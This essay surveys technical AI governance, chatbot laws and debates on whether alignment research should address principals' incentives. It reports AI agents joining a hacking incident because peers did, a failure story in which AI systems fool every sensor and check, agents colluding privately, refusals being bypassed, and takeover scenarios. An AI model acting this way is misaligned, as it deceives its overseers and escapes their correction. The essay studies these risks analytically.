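A research field called technical AI governance has developed to meet these needs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where governments need to intervene, help them compare their options, and give them ways to enforce their decisions. Unlike alignment research, it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. For example, building a flattery test for inspectors is technical governance, while training a chatbot to stop flattering people is alignment, though the same test might serve both.

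Reuel and colleagues arrange the field's open problems in a grid. One axis lists what people need to be able to do, such as assess a system, gain access to it or verify claims about it. The other lists what they need to examine or control: data, computing hardware, models and products in use. Two of the entries directly concern how principals behave.

The first is evaluating *downstream impact*, or what happens to people once a product is in use. For the companion chatbot, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to the two versions and compare their sleep, loneliness and time with friends after several months. A government could learn from the results whether the harm is 6 or 2, which a company that tracks only time spent would not find out. Outside researchers would often need user logs as well, and Reuel and colleagues list access to these as a separate open problem, since people tell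 chatbots very private things.

The second is the *verifiable audit*, whose findings other people can check. An auditor needs to know that the model under examination is the one customers use, and that the company has handed over its real training records. Those records could show whether the company rewarded the model for time spent, and would help an outsider tell whether a failure came from a misaligned AI or a short-sighted manager. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that software that logs an AI agent's decisions and enforces limits on its resources gives regulators natural points to inspect, while poor design can hide what a system does and make it hard to change later.

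*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the latest international research agenda for AI safety as a whole, includes several such tools. It presents the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities for consumer protection and mental health include ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, where a model affirms users' harmful beliefs. They also include real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as in medicine, and monitoring that identifies vulnerable users.

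New York's legislators passed their ban on flattery a month before this agenda appeared, without waiting for researchers to settle how to measure flattery. Critch's mechanism can make a law easier to pass and enforce, but legislators sometimes act without it.

People in the field disagree about whether a lack of tools is the main obstacle. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, a summary of a conference that the research organisation FAR.AI held in Washington that March, concludes that evaluations, standards and safety frameworks are falling behind what policymakers ask of them. Casper and Mindermann write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Both can be true, because the main obstacle varies with the harm. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-generated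 images of child abuse as comparatively mature, with adoption as the main constraint. Where adoption is the constraint, a law will do more good than another technical paper. A trial of a chatbot's effect on loneliness, however, still needs methods that researchers are working out.

### What lawyers and regulators have produced

Legal scholars have started to ask what a company owes for the acts of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, lists two 2025 articles, one by Kolt on governing AI agents and one by O'Keefe and colleagues on designing agents to obey human laws. It also lists an earlier article by Lior that compares AI systems to employees, whose employers can be liable for wrongs they commit at work.

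Liability of this kind would put more of the cost of harm on the principal. An agent designed to obey the law would refuse an illegal order. Neither would stop the manager from choosing Plan S, which is legal and mainly harms the manager's own firm. If a legal plan like this harmed the public, legislators would have to prohibit it before a law-abiding agent had a reason to refuse.

Regulators and legislatures have concentrated on companion chatbots. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into them in September 2025. According to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*, two senators from California asked the commission a month later to examine whether companies could detect and respond to mental health crises. States went further and adopted binding rules, and three of their laws use different methods to change companies' incentives.

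| Law | What companies must do | Effect on a short-sighted company |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 243** (October 2025) | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind minors to take breaks | Injured people can sue, though the cost may arrive years later |
| **California, audit law** (September 2026) | Assess risks to children and submit to independent audits | The company has to look for harm it might prefer not to find |
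| **New York, companion features** (October 2026) | Keep twelve features away from users under 18 | The state can take the profits and impose penalties |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue under SB 243 has drawn attention because the damages could be large. Insurers and investors may respond to that risk before any court does, so companies would face some of the cost sooner. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that California's newer law requires companies to publish their assessments every year. Parents and journalists could then put pressure on a company that does badly.

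Other technical governance groups work mainly on dangers from very powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has studied how countries could verify restrictions on advanced AI research. Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page has a guide for governments on the loss of control of AI systems. This work barely covers chatbots that keep people talking, but verification matters for any race.

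### Slow laws, industry pressure and rules that rest on proxies

Legislation is slow compared with software. Senators introduced the New York bill on 27 January 2026, and it cleared the legislature on 5 June with a unanimous Assembly vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The governor signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Three financial quarters ended between its introduction and its signature, even though the bill was popular. California's first law took effect within three months of its signature, but companies need not begin annual reporting until July 2027, more than 20 months after it was signed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

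New capabilities make the delay worse. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When it took many people to watch one suspect, a law against watching everyone would have been redundant, so there was no such law when AI made mass surveillance cheap.

One reply is that legislators can write laws that need less updating. New York's attorney general, for example, doesn't need a new vote to ban more features that simulate companionship. Fuzzy specifications also have a practical advantage, because broad descriptions of forbidden conduct go out of date more slowly than technical requirements. If researchers anticipate a demand, as Critch suggested, they can have the methods ready when the law passes.

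These replies work reasonably well for harms that build up over years and that a later law can still limit, but badly for harms that are fast or irreversible. MIRI has analysed how governments could lose the ability to slow or stop advanced AI.

Another worry is that companies with a lot to lose will try to shape the rules. Christiano's story about measurable goals included companies that capture their regulators. Rogers (2026) recounts that child-safety groups first supported SB 243 and later argued that the technology industry had got it watered down. They preferred a stricter bill, which the governor did not sign. It would have let minors use companion chatbots only if harm was not foreseeable.

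The Tech Oversight Project (2026) gives the opposite account of New York's bill, saying that lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates wrote it without the industry. More than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners endorsed the bill. The group campaigned for the bill and so has reason to describe it this way, but the bill's contents partly support the claim. The bill lets the attorney general take companies' profits, a power the industry is unlikely to have proposed. California also returned to the subject within a year and added audits, so industry pressure can weaken a law without controlling all later legislation.

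A regulator who can't test a chatbot has to rely on what its maker reports. Independent technical researchers can reduce that reliance by supplying tests. This benefit shrinks if the only people able to build the tests work for AI companies or depend on them for access and money.

Rules can also fail in the same way as the company's own targets, because a regulator needs something to measure. SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours telling minors to take a break, according to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. The reminder is only a proxy for healthy use, so a company can display every reminder and still design the rest of the conversation to keep a child talking.

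New York's broader wording avoids this problem but has others. The law bans outputs that put engagement ahead of a chatbot's safety guardrails, but it does not define those guardrails. If each company sets its own, the ban requires little of a company with weak ones. The law does not define flattery either, so any test for it will be a proxy that companies can train their chatbots to pass. For example, if a test checks only feedback on essays, a chatbot could learn to disagree with users about their essays and still flatter them about everything else.

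Regulators have an advantage over a company because they do not profit when the proxy goes up. They can vary the tests, keep some of them secret and replace those that stop working. They can also check a rule against the outcome it was meant to improve. If a trial found that children who saw the three-hour reminders spent just as long on the chatbot and slept no better, legislators would have grounds to replace the reminders. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes alone for problems that are partly about values, and even with such a trial, legislators would still have to decide how much lost sleep is too much.

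## The case for making principals' incentives part of alignment research

Researchers who keep to intent alignment take the principal's wishes as given, while people in governance try to change those wishes from outside. A third group wants to study principals' incentives as part of alignment research. They argue that many people with conflicting aims will use many AI systems that affect one another, so a method for making one system serve one person leaves much of the danger unaddressed. Some also argue that better alignment can do harm when nobody has considered who will use it.

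### One or many people, one or many AI systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked how technical research could lower the risk of human extinction. They treat the use of AI as *delegation*, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. They sort cases into four types by the number of people and systems, with the number of people first in each label. They spread their 29 research directions unevenly over the four types.

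| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single, such as a sole owner with one assistant (12 directions) | Single/multi, such as a sole owner with a team of AI agents (8 directions) |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single, such as an owner and a manager who share an assistant (5 directions) | Multi/multi, such as two rival firms with their own systems (4 directions) |

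A company counts as one stakeholder if its members are united enough that an AI system could treat it as a single person. Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell when that is so. The firm with the one-year bonus would not count as one stakeholder if its owners wanted Plan L while its manager wanted Plan S. The bonus would then be a multi/single problem, while the race between two firms is multi/multi. But an impatient sole owner who ruins the business still belongs under single/single, where a system succeeds if it does what the owner wants. The grid therefore captures conflict between principals better than short-sightedness.

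Most earlier technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with single/single delegation, but Critch and Krueger did not expect that arrangement to last. Once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to build their own. They call this prediction the *multiplicity thesis*.

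Whether anyone needs to prepare for this in advance depends on how well people would coordinate without new technical tools. Critch and Krueger give historical examples on both sides. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing investors' trading algorithms produced a stock market "flash crash" on 6 May 2010, and commanders in the First World War had not adapted their tactics to the machine gun. Critch and Krueger do not predict which pattern AI will follow, but they conclude that it would be wise to think through multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world urgently needs solutions. Twelve of their 29 research directions concern single/single delegation, so they were proposing to add to existing alignment work, not replace it.

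### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch described how multi/multi delegation might lead to human extinction without any one person or system being mainly responsible. The main story, the "production web", goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that advises managers on how to make more profit.
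2. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and other sectors trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from companies outside this web. Within a few years, software and robots replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
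4. The companies sell people a great wealth of cheap goods. They also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records that would show what the companies are doing.
5. The companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
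6. People eventually agree that the companies are a threat, but by then they depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells other versions with the same ending. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. This last version suggests that national laws alone would not solve the problem.

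Competition to produce more drives all the versions. Critch calls a pattern like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it continues if one participant drops out and does not depend on who does which step. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

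The story leaves it unclear whether the AI systems are aligned. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which sounds like ordinary misalignment, and Kosoy first read it that way. Christiano asked why an aligned automated CEO would not discuss the danger with its board. Critch's answer is more directly about principals than the original story.

At first, the board and the automated chief executive meet regularly so the board can correct the system's course. The board then realises these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so it tells the system to make more decisions on its own. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts deals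 between competitors, as one obstacle.

The system follows its instructions throughout, but the company gradually stops doing what its directors want. This is the same problem as in the race between two firms, except that it involves check-ins rather than product tests.

Critch also warned against treating a very well aligned system as a perfectly aligned one. Suppose each unsupervised decision independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable to the board. The chance that all of them are acceptable is 99 per cent after 100 decisions, but 37 per cent after 10,000. Most of the bad decisions might be trivial, but without check-ins the board would not find out which ones were serious. How much a principal delegates can therefore matter as much as how well the system is aligned.

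Critch proposed two kinds of remedy and thought both were arguably necessary. One is to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing humanity aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. For the second, Critch wanted researchers worried about extinction to study how groups of AI systems interact, as well as fairness, transparency and methods for combining many people's preferences. Critch regarded these as existing areas of research and would not personally have called them alignment research. So Critch and Christiano disagreed mainly about which work deserved attention, and much less about what "alignment" should mean.

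### Why institutions have served people

Competition explains why companies would hand decisions to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) explains what people might lose as a result. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without people.

People influence these institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the institutions need their work and thought. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so most companies have to hire people and sell to people. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. A government that can live on oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes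 can more easily ignore them.

*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence as AI systems replace people. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. People might stay rich for a while as their share of economic decisions shrinks, but later struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems outbid them. This can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions.

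The thesis also implies that short-sighted principals would become more dangerous. Today, a company that mistreats its workers eventually loses them, and one that cheats its customers loses sales. These corrections are slow and unreliable, but they would be even weaker if most of the company's workers and customers were AI systems.

Governments could try to compensate, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that fixing one institution can put more strain on another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Governments would then have to protect people while having less and less reason to do so.

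Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing all this. They ask for four kinds of work:

- measuring how much influence people still have
- preventing AI systems from gaining too much influence
- strengthening human control over important institutions
- "system-wide alignment", which means keeping whole economies and states in line with what people want even when those institutions no longer need people.

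They suggest that economists report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Other researchers could compare how much popular culture comes from people and from AI, or test how strongly AI models can influence people's emotions. Alignment researchers could build the tests of emotional influence, but much of the rest calls for economists, political scientists and sociologists. The thesis is therefore a better argument for an interdisciplinary field than for retraining alignment researchers.

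*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If people who lost their jobs and influence forced governments to slow AI down, the process might stop partway.

Other readers doubted that humans as a whole would lose power. One asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, given that companies mostly serve their owners, and thought a small group of extremely rich and powerful people was the likelier result. One of the paper's co-authors replied that shareholders can have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives do not understand most of what happens in theirs. The reader still saw no plausible story of complete disempowerment. If power did end up with a few owners, human principals would remain in charge, and what they wanted would matter even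 more.

### LaCroix's three axes

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a conceptual case for including principals in alignment research. It begins with the economic theory of principals and agents, in which problems arise when the two have conflicting aims and unequal information. LaCroix applies this theory to AI and adds conflict among the principals themselves, which gives three "axes" along which a system can be misaligned, each with its own institutions.

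| Axis | What goes wrong | Institutions that address it |
|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | The system pursues a proxy that misses the real goal | Safety review boards, regulators, standards bodies, liability rules |
| **Information** | People cannot see or verify what the system does | Audits, transparency rules, incident reports, independent evaluators |
| **Principals** | The system serves some people at the expense of others | Public consultation, representation of affected groups, democratic oversight |

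Predictive policing can go wrong on all three axes. The software uses past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests partly reflect where the police were patrolling. Residents of heavily policed areas can't easily inspect or correct the data, and the police department's wishes count for more than theirs. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, developers who consult more groups may find it harder to write down a single objective.

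LaCroix expects these difficulties to grow as AI systems become more general and affect a wider range of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because its task was narrow and well defined, and few people had competing stakes in it.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, and that alignment research should expand from designing objectives to designing decision procedures and forms of oversight. But lawyers and regulators already build many of the institutions in the table. California, for example, required audits of companion chatbots. Someone who wants governance to set the rules could accept all three axes and keep the existing division of labour. The axes are more useful for showing that technical and institutional choices affect each other, so the people who make them need to work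 together.

The case of an impatient sole owner is as difficult for LaCroix as for Critch and Krueger. The system pursues the goal it was given, the owner can see what it is doing, and there is no other principal to object. It is misaligned only if the owner's long-term interest counts as the real goal, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

### From one system to groups and societies

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a whole can lack it even when all its parts have it. Lightness doesn't compose either, since a machine made entirely of light parts can be heavy. Großmann thinks that aligned systems can similarly form a misaligned group, and that aligned groups can have bad effects on society.

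Some experimental evidence supports the step from single systems to groups. Großmann describes a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who compared single AI systems with organisations of several, using models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave AI agents a shared, cooperative objective and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, though agents that discussed collusion did not always collude. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and showed that pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion.

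As Großmann acknowledges, these experiments use different meanings of alignment, and none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They are evidence that safety training can weaken in groups, which is a narrower claim than the general principle. The same limitation applies to a real hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR, the evaluation group that investigated it, found that AI agents had recognised the attack as unintended but joined in anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". The group clearly influenced this agent, but an agent that hacks because others are hacking was not well aligned in the first place.

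Großmann relies more on mechanisms than on experiments when moving from groups to societies. For example, public bodies have long depended on the effort of submitting a comment or an application to limit how many they receive. If AI assistants each help their own user file hundreds, an office may be unable to cope even if every request is acceptable. Another example comes from a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, which showed that the software can keep sending more police to the same area even if officers accurately record crime wherever they go, because they don't record crime in places they don't visit.

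Großmann's argument also implies limits to what a broader alignment field could achieve, because researchers who learned to align a group of systems would face the problem again once the group dealt with people, institutions and changing incentives. Großmann therefore wants developers to assess likely effects on society during alignment training and keep monitoring them after release, and wants public institutions to become more resilient. Only the assessment during training would widen the job of alignment researchers.

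### How better alignment could make things worse

Critch made the stronger claim in 2024 that any technical advance in AI safety can be harmful, depending on who uses it. An obedient AI system can help its user build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding a model's internals can help a developer work faster in a race, and a truthful model can give accurate answers to someone doing reckless research.

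Critch added that progress in alignment almost always brings powerful AI sooner, because companies immediately use it to improve their products and their own programming tools. Critch did not think this was always bad. If powerful AI arrives later, for instance, a huge stock of computing hardware might already be available, allowing it to improve very abruptly. Critch was asking researchers to form an explicit picture of who would use their results and how, rather than to abandon alignment.

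In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes one way that progress in alignment could backfire. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful, and its developer has a strong incentive to deploy it before it is trustworthy. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". It exists because the developer gets the profit while everyone shares the risk.

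An example shows how the ditch works. Suppose each successful use of a product earns its maker $1, and each failure costs the maker $4 and other people $20. The results for every 100 uses are as follows.

| Failure rate | Maker's decision | Maker's profit | Cost to others | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30 per cent** | Does not launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **10 per cent** | Launches | 50 | 200 | −150 |
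| **2 per cent** | Launches | 90 | 40 | +50 |

The maker launches once the failure rate drops below 20 per cent, but the product does more good than harm only below 4 per cent. Alignment work that reduces failures from 30 to 10 per cent therefore makes things worse, while further work that reduces them to 2 per cent makes things better. If the maker had to pay for the harm to others, it would wait until the rate was below 4 per cent. Liability wouldn't work for a risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate, so a government would have to set the standard before launch. Either way, the gap between the two thresholds is a reason to combine alignment research with rules on deployment, not to stop the research halfway.

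*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the same effect the "dangerous valley problem". It also describes a "bad principal problem", in which better alignment does harm by helping someone who wants to misuse the system.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the bad principal problem for AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, and an aligned one might let the people who control it do the same, since they could rely on it to carry out a long and complicated plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think reducing one risk must increase the other, because developers could in principle align a system with everyone's interests, or align it just enough to prevent a takeover without making it easy to misuse.

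Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less optimistic about current techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The same method can train a model to behave harmfully. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can undo them. Work on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under attack, does not enable misuse as directly. They consider the tradeoff plausible, though they call the matter speculative and discuss only a few techniques.

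Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that social measures usually avoid the tradeoff between preventing takeover and preventing misuse. Slower races between developers, outside risk assessments before deployment and clear liability for harm should all reduce both risks. They see this as a reason to give such measures more weight than narrow technical ones. However, the finding supports leaving the work to governance at least as much as it supports broadening alignment research.

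Misuse also differs from short-termism, since a dictator can plan decades ahead. But in both cases, the more reliably a system follows instructions, the more the outcome depends on those instructions.

### Whether work on obedience still helps

One commenter agreed with Critch that an obedient AI system could be dangerous and could even destroy the world, but would describe that outcome as "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway". This description is useful because it separates two failures with different remedies, as with the firm's misaligned AI and its short-sighted manager.

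The commenter also argued that researchers can reasonably work on obedience without predicting how people will use obedient AI. Anyone who thinks AI with badly specified goals is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people should expect such work to help on balance, even if it brings powerful AI sooner. Another commenter agreed that almost no human misuse could be worse than a superhuman AI completely out of control, but still expected most futures with controllable AI to end very badly.

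Suppose that work on obedience reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 10 per cent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5 to 8 per cent. If the two disasters are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk falls from 25 to 18 per cent. So the work can be worthwhile even if Critch is right that it can be misused. But if it reduced the chance of a takeover only to 18 per cent, the total risk would rise to 26 per cent. Somebody therefore still has to estimate how people will use the results, which is what Critch was asking for.

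Good estimates may be hard to get. Another commenter pointed out that people lack good social models of almost any technology, even in hindsight. Critch had already admitted having no simple way to tell which research is safe.

The discussion produced one practical test. A commenter suggested that some technical work is clearly beneficial, such as public demonstrations of how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Another replied that such work was beneficial only because the researchers had published their results. A disreputable company could make the same discovery, keep it secret, and use it to get around the safeguards itself.

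## Whether aligned AI systems would correct short-sighted principals

If aligned AI systems would talk their principals out of short-sighted plans, alignment researchers could leave work on incentives to others and still prevent most of the harm. People who want to keep the field narrow tend to expect roughly this, while those who want to widen it doubt that principals would listen, or that listening would be enough when a rival is about to overtake them.

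### Whether a catastrophe needs both failures

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.4 chance that powerful AI systems turn out misaligned and an independent 0.5 chance that their principals have seriously bad incentives. If a catastrophe requires both failures, its probability is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If either failure is enough, catastrophe is avoided only when neither occurs, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.7.

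| | Catastrophe needs both failures | Either failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Half the chance of misalignment** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Half the chance of bad incentives** | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| **No misalignment** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **No bad incentives** | 0 | 0.4 |

If a catastrophe needs both failures, making either one less likely reduces the risk in proportion, and preventing one entirely eliminates the risk. If either failure is enough, alignment research can't bring the risk below 0.5. Halving the chance of misalignment still removes 0.1 in both columns, because it helps only where incentives are bad in the first column and only where they are good in the second, and with these numbers the two situations are equally likely. Someone who thinks bad incentives are enough for a catastrophe therefore still has a reason to work on alignment, but can't expect that work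 to eliminate the risk.

In 2021, Rohin Shah discussed Critch's production web together with a similar story that Christiano had just published, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Critch's story puts more weight on poor coordination and Christiano's on a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought that neither story would seem very plausible if people removed either failure or made it much less bad. In Christiano's story, developers train AI systems by having people judge the results, and the systems learn to do whatever people will judge to be good. Some early failures come to light, such as a system that invests in what it knows is a Ponzi scheme. People respond with better sensors and more checks, which work until AI systems do so much of the world's work that they can fool every sensor and check.

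Carl Shulman gave a reason to think the two failures work together. He argued that competition is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Without competition, people could keep such systems under close control, and the extra freedom would be much less dangerous if the systems were well aligned.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is closer to the second column. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, his review of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI systems and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they still face Phase 2, in which those who hand more control to AI outcompete those who hand over less. Mowshowitz doubts that people who cannot agree to pause AI development could agree to limit the use of AI, which he considers much harder.

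One reader of the review objected that the phases overlap, because rivalry between nations already makes alignment harder. If so, the two failures aren't independent. In the extreme case, where misalignment happens only when incentives are bad, the chance of both failures rises to 0.4 and the chance of at least one falls to 0.5. The two columns then start at nearly equal values, though they still differ in what alignment alone can achieve.

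Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Critch described a board that tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in, and he considered the system highly aligned because it obeyed. Christiano called it misaligned. He saw a system that keeps people content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want as a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Christiano's stricter definition makes a catastrophe with aligned AI very unlikely almost by definition, but it also makes alignment harder to achieve.

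In the illustrative numbers, the risk that remains under perfect alignment is 0.5 multiplied by the chance that bad incentives lead to catastrophe without misaligned AI. If honest AI advisers would prevent nine in ten of those catastrophes, the remaining risk would be only 0.05.

### Shulman's argument for honest advisers

Shulman thought aligned AI advisers would prevent most failures caused by short-sighted principals. In a 2021 reply to the production web scenario, he pointed out that power is concentrated. He put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and thought the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. He noted that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than preventing human extinction,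 and that they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

Suppose each government has an AI adviser aligned at least well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination. The adviser would warn leaders that unregulated AI was going to kill them along with everyone else. Within a country, advisers could help the government stop a company or its AI systems from seizing power. Between countries, the governments able to force a slowdown would be few enough to bargain, and rich enough to stay ahead of everyone else even after a large loss. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, similarly concludes that the world could probably survive several superintelligent systems under human control if only a handful of governments had them. Shulman acknowledged that his argument would weaken if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those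 powers could stop them.

Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system. He asked Shulman for a probability, but Shulman didn't give one. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. He thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its own principal would remove well over half of the risk.

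Shulman described how such advisers might work in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, using COVID-19 as his main example. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect themselves, whereas an official who followed a trusted AI adviser's recommendation would have been protected from blame. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. An AI adviser could have given the president a reason to overrule the agency by showing him how the spread of the disease would hurt his chances of re-election. Some European governments haggled over vaccine prices and, by Shulman's estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

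In each of these examples, the adviser shows people that the far-sighted choice is also in their interest. That would help a principal who hasn't noticed a later loss, or whose subordinates are hiding it. It would do little to sway the manager with the one-year bonus, who knows about the later loss but won't be affected by it.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the similar problem that an opposition party might want a vaccine to arrive late so that the government loses the election. Shulman answered that such tactics work because voters blame the wrong people. If even 5 per cent of voters asked an AI adviser which party would leave them better off in four years, and voted accordingly, politicians would have a strong reason to change their behaviour. By the same reasoning, the firm's owners could ask their own adviser what the manager's plan will cost them. Aligned AI might then correct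 a short-sighted principal by informing the people who can vote that principal out or withhold the bonus. This works less well if the people who bear the loss have no such power.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2025 in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Greenblatt expected people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to reject any that would leave humans with no power. Greenblatt thought this would not require much cooperation, because shareholders, board members and politicians each want to keep their own power and would vote to keep it. Greenblatt could imagine powerful people deceiving others, and worried about humans using AI to seize power. But Greenblatt did not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice until the organisations they ran had already deceived them.

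### Why principals might ignore the advice or stop asking

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted that principals would ask useful questions. Byrnes proposed, half seriously, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI system that satisfies their preferences won't create it for them. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have advised against price controls in Venezuela, but he did not ask, did not listen or did not care enough about the result.

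Byrnes and Shulman both used the American restrictions on COVID-19 testing as an example. Officials didn't need an AI system to work out whether banning tests in a pandemic was a good idea. Junior staff would have asked it about the standard procedure, and senior staff would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An obedient system could have answered both questions correctly without anyone lifting the restrictions. Shulman's version of the example depends on someone at the top asking a better question and having the authority to act on the answer.

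Byrnes argued that when a person's short-term and long-term wishes conflict, a system that follows the short-term ones is still following the person's preferences, even if the person ends up miserable, so a bad outcome doesn't prove misalignment. Developers could build a system that gives more weight to what people would want on reflection, but short-sighted people might not choose to use it. A system that overrules its principal is a different remedy with its own dangers.

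Other principals may understand the warning but continue because their rivals do. One commenter compared the adviser to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has described the consequences of warming in detail but has not persuaded governments to do enough about it. Companies have also released AI products despite doubts among their own testers. Shulman, however, thinks a leader facing imminent death is in a position more like nuclear deterrence than climate policy. That distinction is fair for a sudden catastrophe but weaker for a slow loss of influence, where each step does its principal little harm and a successor may suffer the worst of the damage.

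David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called Greenblatt's objection a good one and agreed that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough. He thought it depended on how hard it is to coordinate. People may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Duvenaud imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make irreversible threats first. A state with a less capable diplomat might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later. Duvenaud did not know whether collective problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, and considered this the main empirical uncertainty.

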